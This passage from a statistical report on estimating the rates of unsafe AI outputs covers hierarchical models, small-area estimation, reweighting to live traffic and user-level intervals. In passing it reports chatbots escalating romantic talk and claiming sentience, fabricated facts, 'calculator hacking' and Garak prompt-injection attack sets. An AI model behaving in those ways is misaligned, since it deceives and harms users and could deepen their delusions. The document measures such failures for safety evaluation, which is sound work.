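Direct sampling may be enough to estimate an average over ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehavior at about 0.003% of traffic, a rate at which 100,000 conversations would contain about three cases.

### Adding the results to a hierarchical model

An importance-sampling estimate can enter the beta-binomial model as if it were a count. An estimate of 0.0001 with a relative standard error of 50% carries about as much information as 4 unsafe outputs in 40,000. The evaluator should use a smaller equivalent count if the proposal distribution might have missed some kinds of failure, because the standard error doesn't account for that risk.

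A few such estimates could settle which distribution to use. In the invented dataset, the evaluator could randomly pick 30 of the 150 prompts with no unsafe output and draw 500 proposal outputs for each. If the estimates are reliable around 0.0001, about 7 of the 30 should fall below that value under the beta model, 17 under the point-mass model and none under the logit-normal. This would take 15,000 outputs, about as many as sampling 90 more from every prompt that hasn't failed, but it would separate the beta from the point-mass model more clearly than that extra sampling would. The choice has to be random because picking prompts that look suspicious would make the whole group seem riskier than it is.

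Extrapolation can check the high-risk end of the distribution. If θ follows a beta distribution, the line of Jones and colleagues holds for values of θ close to 1, and its slope is −β. A line much flatter than the fitted β implies, through prompts that nearly always fail, would mean that the real distribution has more of these prompts than the fitted beta predicts, and that shrinkage is pulling their estimates down too far. The slope does not depend on α, which governs the low-risk prompts and the success rate after many attempts.

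The failure times behind the calibrated bounds can enter the likelihood directly. A prompt whose first unsafe output was the 40th contributes θ × (1 − θ)³⁹, and one with 500 outputs, all safe, contributes (1 − θ)⁵⁰⁰. The bounds are predictions, so treating them as observations would count the same evidence twice. They can still be included as a feature of each prompt, to give the model a better starting estimate for unsampled prompts.

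## Estimating risk for regions of prompts

Operators often act on whole regions of prompts, for example by adding a filter for one topic or delaying release in one language. They need the misbehavior rate of each region, but some regions will have few or no test outputs. Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem, because a national survey may reach only a few people in each county.

### Small-area estimation

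A *direct estimate* for an area uses only the answers collected there. *Small-area estimation* combines the direct estimate with data from other areas. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, credit the US National Center for Health Statistics with pioneering early versions, which relied on implicit assumptions about how areas resemble each other. Later methods make those assumptions explicit in a statistical model.

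Fay and Herriot (1979) wanted to estimate average income in places with fewer than 1,000 people, using the 1970 census. Their *area-level model* has two parts:

direct estimate = true value + sampling error

true value = prediction from the area's features + area effect

The area effect is whatever the features fail to predict. If σ² is the variance of the area effects and ψ is the variance of the sampling error, the best estimate is

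γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ² / (σ² + ψ)

This is the shrinkage formula with a regression prediction in place of the group mean. Fay and Herriot presented evidence that its estimates had a smaller average error than either the sample estimates or county averages. The Census Bureau then used the new estimates in a program that shared federal revenue with local governments.

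For an evaluator, the areas are prompt regions and the direct estimate is a region's raw rate. The model needs only one rate and one sampling variance per region, so it can work from published summary tables. But it treats the sampling variance, ψ, as known. According to *Unifying small area estimators based on area-level and unit-level models through calibration* (2024), analysts typically estimate ψ from each area's own data and then treat it as exact. This works badly when failures are rare. If a region has no unsafe outputs in 20, its estimated sampling variance is zero, so γ is 1 and the estimated risk is exactly 0%. The usual remedy, which Rao and Rao describe, is to smooth the variances across areas. If the average rate is 5% and regional rates have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, a smoothed variance gives a γ of about a third and a risk estimate of 3.4% for this region.

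Battese, Harter and Fuller (1988) modeled individual observations instead of area averages, using satellite data to help estimate county crop acreage (Ghosh, *Small Area Estimation*). Their *unit-level model* models each observation using its own features, an effect shared by the whole area and an individual error (*A Nested Error Regression Model with High Dimensional Parameter*, 2022). The estimate for an area then uses the average features of its whole population, not just those of the sampled units.

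*A Two-Stage Bayesian Small Area Estimation Approach for Proportions* (2023) notes that unit-level models have outperformed area-level models, but that the standard unit-level model ignores sampling weights. An evaluator could easily run into this problem. If half the test prompts in a region were selected because they caused misbehavior before, the model will overestimate that region's risk unless it includes the reason for selection as a feature.

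### A model for rare unsafe outputs

Both classic models assume roughly normal errors, which is a poor fit for counts that are mostly zero. A *logistic multilevel model* keeps their structure but gives each prompt a binomial count of unsafe outputs. For prompt i in region r,

log-odds of θᵢ = μ + b × xᵢ + uᵣ + vᵢ

Here μ is the overall level and xᵢ is a feature of the prompt, such as its length, with coefficient b. All prompts in a region share the region effect uᵣ, and each prompt also has its own effect vᵢ. Both effects come from normal distributions centered on zero, with standard deviations σᵤ and σᵥ that the analyst estimates from the data. The model has three levels, with outputs grouped within prompts and prompts within regions.

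For example, if μ is −4.3 and the other terms are zero, θ is 1.3%. A region effect of 0.7 roughly doubles this to 2.7%. Adding a prompt effect of 2 raises it to 17%.

The region's misbehavior rate is the average of θ over its prompts, which can be far above the θ of a typical prompt. With μ = −4.3 and σᵥ = 1.84, from the logit-normal model fitted earlier, a prompt with vᵢ = 0 has θ = 1.3%, but the average is 4.7%. An analyst who sets vᵢ to zero and converts the region's log-odds to a probability would report less than a third of the region's rate. The correct calculation averages θ over both the distribution of prompt effects and the region's mix of features.

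Separating region effects from prompt effects also requires testing several prompts in each region. With only one prompt, the risk could come from the region or the prompt, no matter how many outputs are sampled. Repeated outputs from each prompt are still needed to distinguish prompt effects from chance.

The features can be combined in more complex ways than a simple sum. Rao and Rao describe work by Beaumont and colleagues (2024), who trained a random forest, a flexible machine-learning predictor, and used its prediction as the single feature in an area-level model. This approach performed well even when a linear model was correct. An evaluator could similarly use a text classifier's predicted risk as xᵢ and let the region effects correct the classifier where it is consistently wrong. Random forests need many areas, though, and ten topics would be too few.

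### Three regions compared

Suppose an evaluator finds that misbehavior rates across regions follow a Beta(2, 38) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a prior strength of 40. Three of the regions give these results, if all outputs within a region are independent:

| Region | Unsafe outputs | Raw rate | Partially pooled estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 20% | 8.0% | 2% to 17% |
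| B | 3 of 20 | 15% | 8.3% | 3% to 16% |
| C | 30 of 200 | 15% | 13.3% | 9% to 18% |

Region A has the highest raw rate but the lowest estimate, because the prior has the weight of 40 outputs and the region has only ten. Regions B and C have the same raw rate, but C's estimate stays much closer to it. The intervals overlap a lot, so the new ranking is only a best guess, and identifying the riskiest region takes further calculation.

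The prior strength is ten times that of the prompts in the invented dataset, because regional averages vary less than single prompts do. Under Beta(2, 38), regional rates have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for the prompts. If the invented dataset's prompts came from such regions, regional differences would account for only 12% of the variance in θ. Even an evaluator who knew every regional rate exactly would then learn little about a prompt from its region.

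### When a few prompts produce all the failures

Region C's 200 outputs might come from 20 prompts with ten outputs each. If three of those prompts produced unsafe outputs every time and the other 17 never did, the result would still be 30 unsafe outputs in 200. But the evaluator would have learned only that three of the 20 prompts are dangerous, and another 20 prompts from the same region could easily include one dangerous prompt or six.

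The usual formula for independent outputs gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for region C's raw rate. Calculating the standard error from the 20 prompt rates instead gives 8.2 points.

The pooled estimate also changes, because it depends on how much information the outputs provide. If regional rates follow Beta(2, 38) and prompts vary overall as they do in the invented dataset, two outputs to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.18 within a region. The average of ten outputs to one prompt then has 1 + 9 × 0.18, or 2.6, times the variance of the average of ten independent outputs, so the 200 outputs provide about as much information as 76 independent ones.

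| Assumption about region C | Independent outputs that the 200 are worth | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs are independent | 200 | 13.3% | 9% to 18% |
| Prompts vary as in the invented dataset | 76 | 11.6% | 6% to 18% |
| Each prompt always fails or never fails | 20 | 8.3% | 3% to 16% |

In the last row, regions B and C have the same estimate if B's 20 outputs came from 20 different prompts. C's apparent lead came entirely from counting the same three prompts ten times. A three-level model can estimate from the counts which row is closest to the truth, but only if the evaluator keeps the results for each prompt and not just the regional totals.

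Luettgau and colleagues found this kind of clustering when they tested the HiBayES framework on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They ran four models on 165 tasks, with about ten repeats per task and model at each setting. The models solved most tasks either every time or never. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial model, based on a criterion that estimates how well each would predict new data. GAIA measures capability, but a safety benchmark would produce the same pattern if each of its prompts nearly always led to a failure or nearly always to a refusal.

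### Ways to draw the regions

The simplest regions come from a fixed taxonomy, such as the risk categories of AIRBench or a list of languages. The results are easy to understand, and an operator can count how much traffic falls into each category. But a category like "chemistry" may contain both homework questions and requests for help making weapons, so its average risk describes neither group.

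Another approach groups prompts by their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. This needs no labels and finds near-copies that a taxonomy would treat as separate evidence. But the clusters may not correspond to anything a policy team recognizes, and they can change when the evaluator adds prompts.

A third approach avoids boundaries by replacing the region effect uᵣ with a smooth function of the prompt's position in embedding space, so that nearby prompts have similar risks. Kher and colleagues suggest a Gaussian process for this. In a common version, the correlation between two prompts' effects is exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them and ℓ is a scale that the analyst estimates. The correlation is 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.01 at distance 3ℓ. The model should still include a separate effect vᵢ for each prompt, because near-identical paraphrases can differ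 greatly in risk.

Statisticians use similar models to make estimates for small geographic areas. *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes* (2026) extends the Fay–Herriot model to agricultural data, using spatial information to account for differences between neighboring areas. Rao and Rao describe a study in which Wakefield and colleagues (2026) estimated the prevalence of yes/no outcomes in African countries, where the available features were weak. Sharing information between nearby areas made the estimates considerably more precise than direct estimates.

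This is encouraging for evaluators, who also tend to lack good features. But distance in embedding space may be a worse guide to risk than distance on a map. A question about treating a poisoning and a request to poison someone can have similar embeddings but very different values of θ.

| Regions | What the evaluator needs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taxonomy | A label for every prompt | Clear meaning and known traffic shares | Mixes prompts with very different risks |
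| Embedding clusters | Embeddings and a number of clusters | Finds near-copies without labels | Clusters can be hard to interpret or unstable |
| Smooth risk | Embeddings and a distance scale | Gives estimates between tested prompts | Similar meaning may not imply similar risk |

A sensible default is to report results by taxonomy category and add clusters of near-copies as an extra level within each category. This preserves the categories' meaning and avoids counting ten rewordings of one request as ten independent prompts.

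### Clusters that share one risk

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and three colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, contains the fullest test of embedding clusters so far. An earlier version used the method to compare how well different model architectures withstand attacks. The 2026 version also measures how common near-copies are by scoring how clustered the prompts are in 15 benchmark sets or subsets. A score of 0.5 means the prompts are randomly scattered, and scores near 1 mean they are strongly clustered. All 15 scored above 0.6. The standard HarmBench requests were among the least clustered, at 0.63, while one set of attack prompts scored 0.88.

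The method gives all prompts in a cluster the same success probability and doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. The researchers draw many possible numbers of clusters from a prior distribution and give more weight to those that make the observed counts more probable. The prior is fairly narrow, with about 95% of its probability between 20 and 40 clusters for a set of 58 prompts.

The researchers tested the method on four attack sets from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. Each set had 36 to 64 prompts, and the sets covered problems such as instructions hidden in a translation task and code that relies on nonexistent software packages. Two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, answered every prompt 25 times. The researchers then held out a fifth of the prompts at a time and predicted their results from the rest.

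Clustering reduced the average prediction error in all eight combinations of model and attack set, by 4% to 73% compared with using one common rate for all prompts. The largest reduction was on a set of prompts asking the model to produce control codes for computer terminals, which contained many near-copies. This is good evidence that similar prompts have similar risks, at least in sets that people built by varying a few templates.

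On the control-code prompts, clusters based on embeddings predicted slightly better than clusters that people drew. Clusters based only on which words the prompts share did better still, but on another set of prompts, for one of the two models, they barely beat the common rate.

The method assigns one risk to all prompts in a cluster and shares no information between clusters, since each cluster has its own flat Beta(1, 1) prior. The comparison included a single common rate and a separate, unrelated rate for every prompt, but no model with partial pooling, so the results don't show that prompts in a cluster should share exactly one risk. Llewellyn and colleagues mention letting risk vary within clusters as a possible extension.

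Both extremes cause problems in the results. As in the earlier example of rare failures, the flat prior overestimates low rates. On the set about nonexistent packages, the raw success rate was 4% for both models, but giving every prompt its own flat prior raised the estimate to 7%.

Complete pooling within clusters can make the intervals too narrow. On the control-code prompts with Mamba, the ordinary 95% interval for the average success rate was 22% to 40%. The clustered model's interval was only 24% to 28%, even though the model is meant to correct for having fewer independent prompts than the test set suggests. The model treats every output in a cluster as independent evidence, and its interval covers uncertainty about the risks of the tested clusters but not new ones. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new prompts needs the wider interval that comes from letting risk vary within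 and between clusters.

### Domains and subdomains

HiBayES pools between groups as well as within them. In its second test, Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Each benchmark's log-odds vary around a value for its domain, which varies around a value for the language model. The estimate for a benchmark with few items therefore moves towards its domain's value, and the estimate for a domain with few items moves towards the language model's overall value.

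With 257 to 3,498 items per benchmark, the estimates moved little, and the comparison led to much the same conclusions as ordinary t-tests. On a benchmark of data-science code, for example, the two models' 95% intervals were 34% to 40% and 47% to 53%. The test shows that the method works on large datasets but gives little evidence about sparse ones, where pooling matters most.

The priors in that test would need to change for sparse safety data. They favor standard deviations between domains of about 0.1 or less on the log-odds scale. Around a rate of 5%, a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the range within one standard deviation at only 4.5% to 5.5%. Thousands of items can outweigh such a prior, but with 20 outputs per region, the prior would give regions with very different risks nearly the same estimate. A prior that allows standard deviations of 1 or more is safer, since a tenfold difference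 in low rates is about 2.3 on this scale.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a model that assumes domains are unrelated and pools evidence only between subdomains of the same domain. The paper argues that failures at coding reveal little about performance in law, while failures in Python are informative about C++. The assumption that domains are unrelated is harder to defend for safety. A change that weakens a language model's refusals could raise risk in every domain, and a statistical model that treats domains as unrelated couldn't use evidence from one to revise its estimate for another.

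Subdomain success rates in HIP-LLM follow a beta distribution whose mean and prior strength are uncertain. The analyst gives ranges rather than exact values for the priors on these two quantities, so the results are also ranges. This is useful when a domain has only two subdomains, as in the paper's experiments, because two rates are very little evidence of how much subdomains vary. The amount of pooling then depends largely on the prior, and a range of results shows that dependence.

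A simulation in the paper compared several methods when the true overall success rate was 58.6%. With 100 to 1,000 results per subdomain and the correct weights, HiBayES missed by 1.1 percentage points and separate estimates with flat priors missed by 0.8. HIP-LLM's errors ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 points. These results suggest that pooling helps little with four subdomains and hundreds of results in each, but the differences are too small compared with the 90% intervals, which were about 6 points wide, to establish that pooling hurts. The paper's larger simulation is less reliable because two of HIP-LLM's reported ranges of medians lie entirely outside their 90% intervals, which is impossible.

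### Reweighting to a target mix

An evaluator with an estimate for each region can calculate the misbehavior rate for any mix of regions. *Poststratification* multiplies each region's rate by its share of the target traffic and adds up the results:

misbehavior rate = Σ (traffic share of region r × misbehavior rate of region r)

The next table uses the three regions above, with the middle estimate for region C, and adds a region D that the evaluator hasn't tested. Region D's estimate is the mean of the common distribution, 5%.

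| Region | Share of test outputs | Share of traffic | Estimated rate | Contribution to the traffic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 50% | 8.0% | 4.0 points |
| B | 9% | 30% | 8.3% | 2.5 points |
| C | 87% | 10% | 11.6% | 1.2 points |
| D | 0% | 10% | 5.0% | 0.5 points |

The rate for the target traffic is 8.2%. Weighting the same regional estimates by each region's share of test outputs would give 11.1%, because most of the test outputs came from a risky region that few users visit.

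The weights also show where more testing would help. When the common distribution is known, the traffic average has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. Region A accounts for 73% of the variance because it makes up half the traffic but has only ten outputs. Another 200 outputs in region C would barely make the average more precise.

HIP-LLM includes this reweighting at both levels of its hierarchy, and its tests on real models show how much the mix of questions can matter. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, and 55% on RACE-H, a set of school reading tests. Its average is 87% if nine in ten questions resemble BoolQ and the rest resemble RACE-H, but 59% if those proportions are reversed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, the same change lowers the average only from 89% to 85%. GPT-4o's low RACE-H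 score may partly reflect a problem with answer format or scoring, since the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82% on that test.

Some published averages use weights that don't match real usage. When Luettgau and colleagues estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance, they criticized the raw average for giving too much weight to reasoning, which had over five times as many items as coding. Their model's overall estimate fell midway between coding, at 47%, and reasoning, at 84%. Llewellyn and colleagues similarly give every cluster equal weight. Equal weights describe a typical domain or cluster, but a forecast for users needs weights based on each one's share of real use. HIP-LLM's main results use benchmark dataset sizes as weights, which HIP-LLM describes as a stand-in for real usage data.

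Poststratification corrects the balance between regions but not the choice of prompts within them. If testers wrote unusually difficult medical questions, the medical estimate will be too high for ordinary patients, whatever weight it gets. Using smaller regions reduces this problem, for instance by splitting medical questions by language and by whether the user mentions self-harm. But it also leaves less data in each region, which is why survey statisticians often combine poststratification with a multilevel model. If the model includes prompt features, the evaluator can also predict θ for each prompt in a sample of real traffic and average the predictions.

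### Regions with no data

A region with no test outputs has no raw rate, so its estimate comes entirely from the model. Without features, region D's distribution is Beta(2, 38) itself, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 13.5%. This interval assumes that region D is like the tested regions. In a table, the point estimate of 5% could look like a measurement, so the evaluator should mark it as a prediction.

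Features can narrow the interval. If risk is higher in languages with little training data, the regression can predict a higher rate for an untested language of that kind. A smooth or spatial model can instead use data from neighboring regions. Rao and Rao cite Chung and Datta (2022), who used correlations between neighboring areas to estimate averages for areas with no sample. HIP-LLM can do neither for a whole new domain because it assumes that the domains are unrelated, so its estimate would depend only on the analyst's prior.

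Errors in the regression matter most for regions with little data, since their estimates depend on it most. But standard fitting methods give more weight to areas with precise direct estimates. Rao and Rao describe an alternative by Jiang, Nguyen and Rao (2011) that gives more weight to areas with noisy direct estimates. It can be much more accurate when the regression has the wrong form, and it does about as well as the standard method when the form is right and there are many areas.

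No fitting method can correct the estimate for a region that is untested because it is different. Testers may have skipped a language because none of them speak it, or a new tool because it didn't exist yet. The model treats such a region's effect as coming from the same distribution as the others, and the data can't be used to check that assumption. Even a small test of the region helps. With one output for each of 20 prompts, no unsafe outputs would lower region D's estimate from 5% to 3.3%, while five would raise it to 11.7%. Fifteen would raise it to 28%, but a result that extreme should lead the evaluator to doubt that region D belongs with the others, and to estimate its rate separately.

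## From prompts to users and live traffic

Operators also need to know how many users get unsafe outputs. They can't calculate this from the misbehavior rate per message alone, because some users send far more messages than others, and some send riskier ones.

### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose one output in 10,000 is unsafe and every message carries the same risk. A user who sends m messages gets at least one unsafe output with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^m.

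| Messages sent | Chance of at least one unsafe output |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 39% |

If a typical conversation has ten messages, the operator could truthfully report that failures affect 0.01% of messages, 0.1% of conversations or 39% of the users who send 5,000 messages.

The share of users affected also depends on the length of the period. When 0.15% of users are affected each week, the yearly share is 0.15% if they are always the same people and about 7.5% if each week's cases are independent.

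OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gizmodo converts these shares to about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages, out of 18 billion messages a week. That is about three such messages per affected user. The average user sends about 22 messages a week, so if the signs were scattered at random across messages, about 0.22% of users would show them, three times the reported share. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true ratio could be from 1.5 to 5.

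Test results can be ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that the rate per response can't be calculated from this count, even though responses are what users receive. For one of the four prompts, only about half of the sampled responses were judged more harmful.

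### Heavy use and riskier use

A user who sends 5,000 messages, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of an unsafe output, can expect 0.5 unsafe outputs. A user who sends 100 messages with a risk of 1 in 200 each can expect the same number. The first user sends many messages at the ordinary failure rate, while the second asks for things that the model handles badly. Blocking a few kinds of prompt might help the second user but would do little for the first.

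Counting people as affected after a single event mixes volume with rate. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examines AI agents on the social network Chirper, labels an account toxic after one toxic post, so an account that posts more is more likely to get the label even if its rate is ordinary. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports both volume and rate for Moltbook, another network of AI agents. Ten accounts produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items. Six of them had a toxic share of 63% to 65%, so they were both prolific and unusually toxic. On Chirper, by contrast, most toxic posts came from the many moderately toxic accounts.

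People who use a chatbot more also use it differently. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months. People who were active on more days wrote more complex messages and did more professional work with the chatbot. These differences were present early on, and individual habits changed little over time.

Such differences in use can change the risk per message. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found moderate or severe potential for this in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software development. Heavy users who mostly write code could therefore have a lower risk per message than light users who ask for personal advice.

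Products also attract different users. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) found that user hostility varied 13-fold between models. Hostility varied far more in users' first messages than in those sent after a reply, so most of the gap came from who used each model. A difference in misbehavior per user between two products could also come from who uses them.

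### User effects and prompt effects

The logistic model for regions also works for users, with a user effect sᵤ in place of the region effect. For prompt i from user u,

log-odds of θᵢ = μ + b × xᵢ + sᵤ + vᵢ

As before, xᵢ is a feature of the prompt and vᵢ is the prompt's own effect. If μ is −9.2 and the other terms are zero, θ is 1 in 10,000. A user effect of 2.3 raises θ to about 1 in 1,000.

θ depends on the text and settings the model receives, not on who sent them. The user effect represents whatever the features leave out, such as a habit of rewording refused requests or a set of stored preferences, so better features should make it smaller.

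Live traffic usually contains one output per prompt, so separating vᵢ from chance requires replaying some logged prompts several times. Separating user effects from topic effects requires users who ask about several topics and topics that many users ask about.

### Counts with unequal exposure

An analyst who only needs each user's rate of unsafe outputs can use a simpler model. The *gamma-Poisson model* treats the number of messages as *exposure*, the amount of opportunity for a failure. If user u sends mᵤ messages and has rate λᵤ, the model is

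unsafe outputs ~ Poisson(mᵤ × λᵤ), with λᵤ ~ Gamma(c, d)

The Poisson distribution describes counts of rare events, and the gamma distribution describes how the rate varies between users. Its mean is c/d. After y unsafe outputs in m messages, the estimated rate is

(c + y) / (d + m)

so the common distribution counts for as much as d messages. When failures are rare, the results are nearly the same as those of a beta-binomial model with α = c and α + β = d.

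Suppose c is 0.2 and d is 2,000, which gives an average rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Messages | Unsafe outputs | Raw rate per 10,000 | Estimated rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 500 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 6 | 4.6 |

The second user's raw rate is over 80 times the fourth's, but their estimates are close, because one failure in 20 messages is weak evidence of a high rate.

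The chance that a randomly chosen user gets no unsafe output in m messages is (d / (d + m))^c. For 5,000 messages this is 78%, so the chance of at least one unsafe output is 22%, compared with 39% if every user had the same rate. For 100 messages, the chance of at least one is about 1% in both cases. Differences between users therefore matter mainly for forecasts about heavy use.

The model assumes that a user's rate is unrelated to how many messages they send. Since heavy users ask for different things than light users, the analyst should let the average rate depend on activity, for example by fitting c and d separately for the two groups.

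### When most users have no unsafe outputs

If a million users each send 20 messages, with an average risk of 1 in 10,000 per message, about 2,000 users will get an unsafe output. That count is enough to estimate the average rate to within about 5%, but it gives almost no information about how rates vary between users, because it would be about 2,000 whether or not everyone had the same rate.

As with prompts, the evidence about variation comes from users with two or more unsafe outputs. Among a million users, the expected number of such users is 2 if everyone has the same rate and 12 under the gamma distribution above. Among 10,000 users, there would probably be none in either case, so any estimate of the spread would come from the prior.

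Heavy users provide much more information about how much rates vary between users. Among 1,000 people who send 5,000 messages each, about 393 would get at least one unsafe output if all users had the same rate, compared with about 222 under the gamma distribution. But the spread among heavy users may not apply to light users, who make different requests.

A light user's record adds almost nothing to the estimate of that user's risk. Twenty safe outputs lower the estimate from 1.00 to 0.99 per 10,000. The topics the person asks about are a better guide, so the analyst can poststratify the regional estimates to that person's mix of topics.

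Public data have even fewer conversations per user. After filtering, the WildChat collection that Hicke and Tomlinson used had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million hashed IP addresses, or about 1.4 per address. An address also doesn't reliably identify one person, since people can share an address or use several.

### Intervals that resample users

Messages from one user, like repeated outputs to one prompt, provide less information than the same number of independent messages. The factor by which this increases the variance of an estimated rate is the *design effect*:

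design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of messages per user and ρ is the intraclass correlation between messages from the same user. With 20 messages per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. A sample of 20,000 messages from 1,000 users gives as much information as about 6,900 independent messages, and the interval should be 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individuals, measured a ρ of 0.258 with 20 outputs per prompt. That gives a design effect of 5.9, so its 2,400 outputs were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

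For rare failures, ρ is often much smaller than 0.1. If the average risk is 1 in 10,000, a ρ of 0.1 would make the standard deviation of users' rates 32 times the average. The gamma distribution above implies a ρ of only about 0.0005, but even that gives a design effect of 3.5 when each user has 5,000 messages.

When users send different numbers of messages, analysts often use the average number per user as m in the design effect formula. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calls this a reasonable approximation, but it fails when a few users send most of the messages. Suppose 90% of users send 10 messages and 10% send 110. The average is 20, which gives a design effect of 2.9 when ρ is 0.1. The right value of m is the average over messages rather than users, which is 65 because most messages come from the heavy users.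 The design effect is then 7.4.

The analyst can avoid the formula by resampling users. This means drawing users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, keeping all of each drawn user's messages, and recalculating the misbehavior rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates is the interval. This *cluster bootstrap* reflects the actual differences in activity and any dependence between a user's messages. Resampling individual messages would break up each user's record and produce intervals that are too narrow.

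Anglin tested these methods on simulated texts grouped by person, with a ρ of about 0.1. With three texts per person, 95% intervals from resampling individual texts contained the true value about 92% of the time. With 30 texts per person and only 20 people, a version of the cluster bootstrap also fell short of 95%, at 91.7%, while resampling people and then texts within each person reached 94.7%. This shortfall is less of a concern for an evaluator with thousands of users, unless a handful of them account for most of the unsafe outputs.

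The bootstrap fails if no user has an unsafe output, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. The exact limit used earlier for prompts still works if the analyst counts users instead. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen users is affected, the 95% upper limit on the share of users affected is 0.3%.

Differences between users largely cancel out when two models are compared on the same users' prompts. *Who Gets Named* notes that a design-effect correction would be a mistake in such comparisons. The analyst can instead calculate the difference between the models for each user and resample those differences.

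### Dependence within conversations

A model's replies become part of the prompt for its next reply, so one failure can make another more likely. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs mostly got worse as they went on.

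Unsafe outputs cluster, so a formula that assumes messages fail independently overstates the share of conversations with at least one failure. An analyst can instead count those conversations directly, or treat a run of nearby failures as one episode.

Failures can also change how much people use the product. In the logs studied by Moore and colleagues, conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether it came from the user or the chatbot. This doesn't show that such messages caused the extra length, but it casts doubt on the gamma-Poisson model's assumption that failures don't affect the number of messages. If misbehavior keeps people talking, the failure rate per message understates the harm.

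### Published figures and their denominators

Published studies count different things. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, reports a range for how many conversations contain a toxic model response, because the count depends on the classifier. The table compares *ShareChat* with the other sources.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
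| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in users | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | The same | Messages | 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% |
| *ShareChat* | Toxic model responses | Conversations | 3.0% to 5.8% |
| Moore and colleagues | Chatbot presents itself as sentient | Chatbot messages | 21.2% |
| Moore and colleagues | The same | Participants | 18 of 19 |

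None of these figures measures the share of ordinary users who get an unsafe output. OpenAI's figures describe signs of distress in users. For model failures, it reports only relative changes, such as a 65% drop in undesired responses in conversations about self-harm. The participants in Moore and colleagues' study volunteered because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so we can't infer from 18 of 19 how common the behavior is among users in general.

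OpenAI's user and message rates don't always count the same thing. It reports that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing the total number of these messages by the total number of these users therefore doesn't give the number of messages per affected user.

Converting between denominators, such as users and conversations, requires further assumptions. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies ChatGPT's weekly figure of 0.15% of users to all the main AI platforms in the United States to estimate a number of conversations. The paper acknowledges that one user may have several such conversations and that ChatGPT's users may not be representative of users on other platforms. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable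 figure for Gemini.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In the forecasting tests by Williams and colleagues, a new model answers real conversations before its release. The tests used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases and tracked 20 categories of misbehavior.

The figures given earlier for predicting the direction of larger changes, 92% for the simulation and 54% for prompts that had caused failures before, come from only 13 comparisons. The simulation was correct in 12 of them and the prompts in 7. This is good evidence that the simulation was better, but 13 cases are too few to say by how much. Across all tracked categories, including types of deception that those prompts didn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

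Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably reflects stable differences between categories. With GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts appeared in 322 of every 100,000 replies and extremist content in about 5. A baseline that assumes unchanged rates also captures these differences, which helps explain why the simulation did no better than the baseline overall for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer than the baseline for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21.

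The method estimates the rate of each category of misbehavior, not the risk for each user. It samples individual user messages, so users who send more messages have more weight in the estimates. It grades only the reply to the sampled message, and OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis. The error bars are calculated as if replies were independent, so they are too narrow if the sample includes many messages from the same users.

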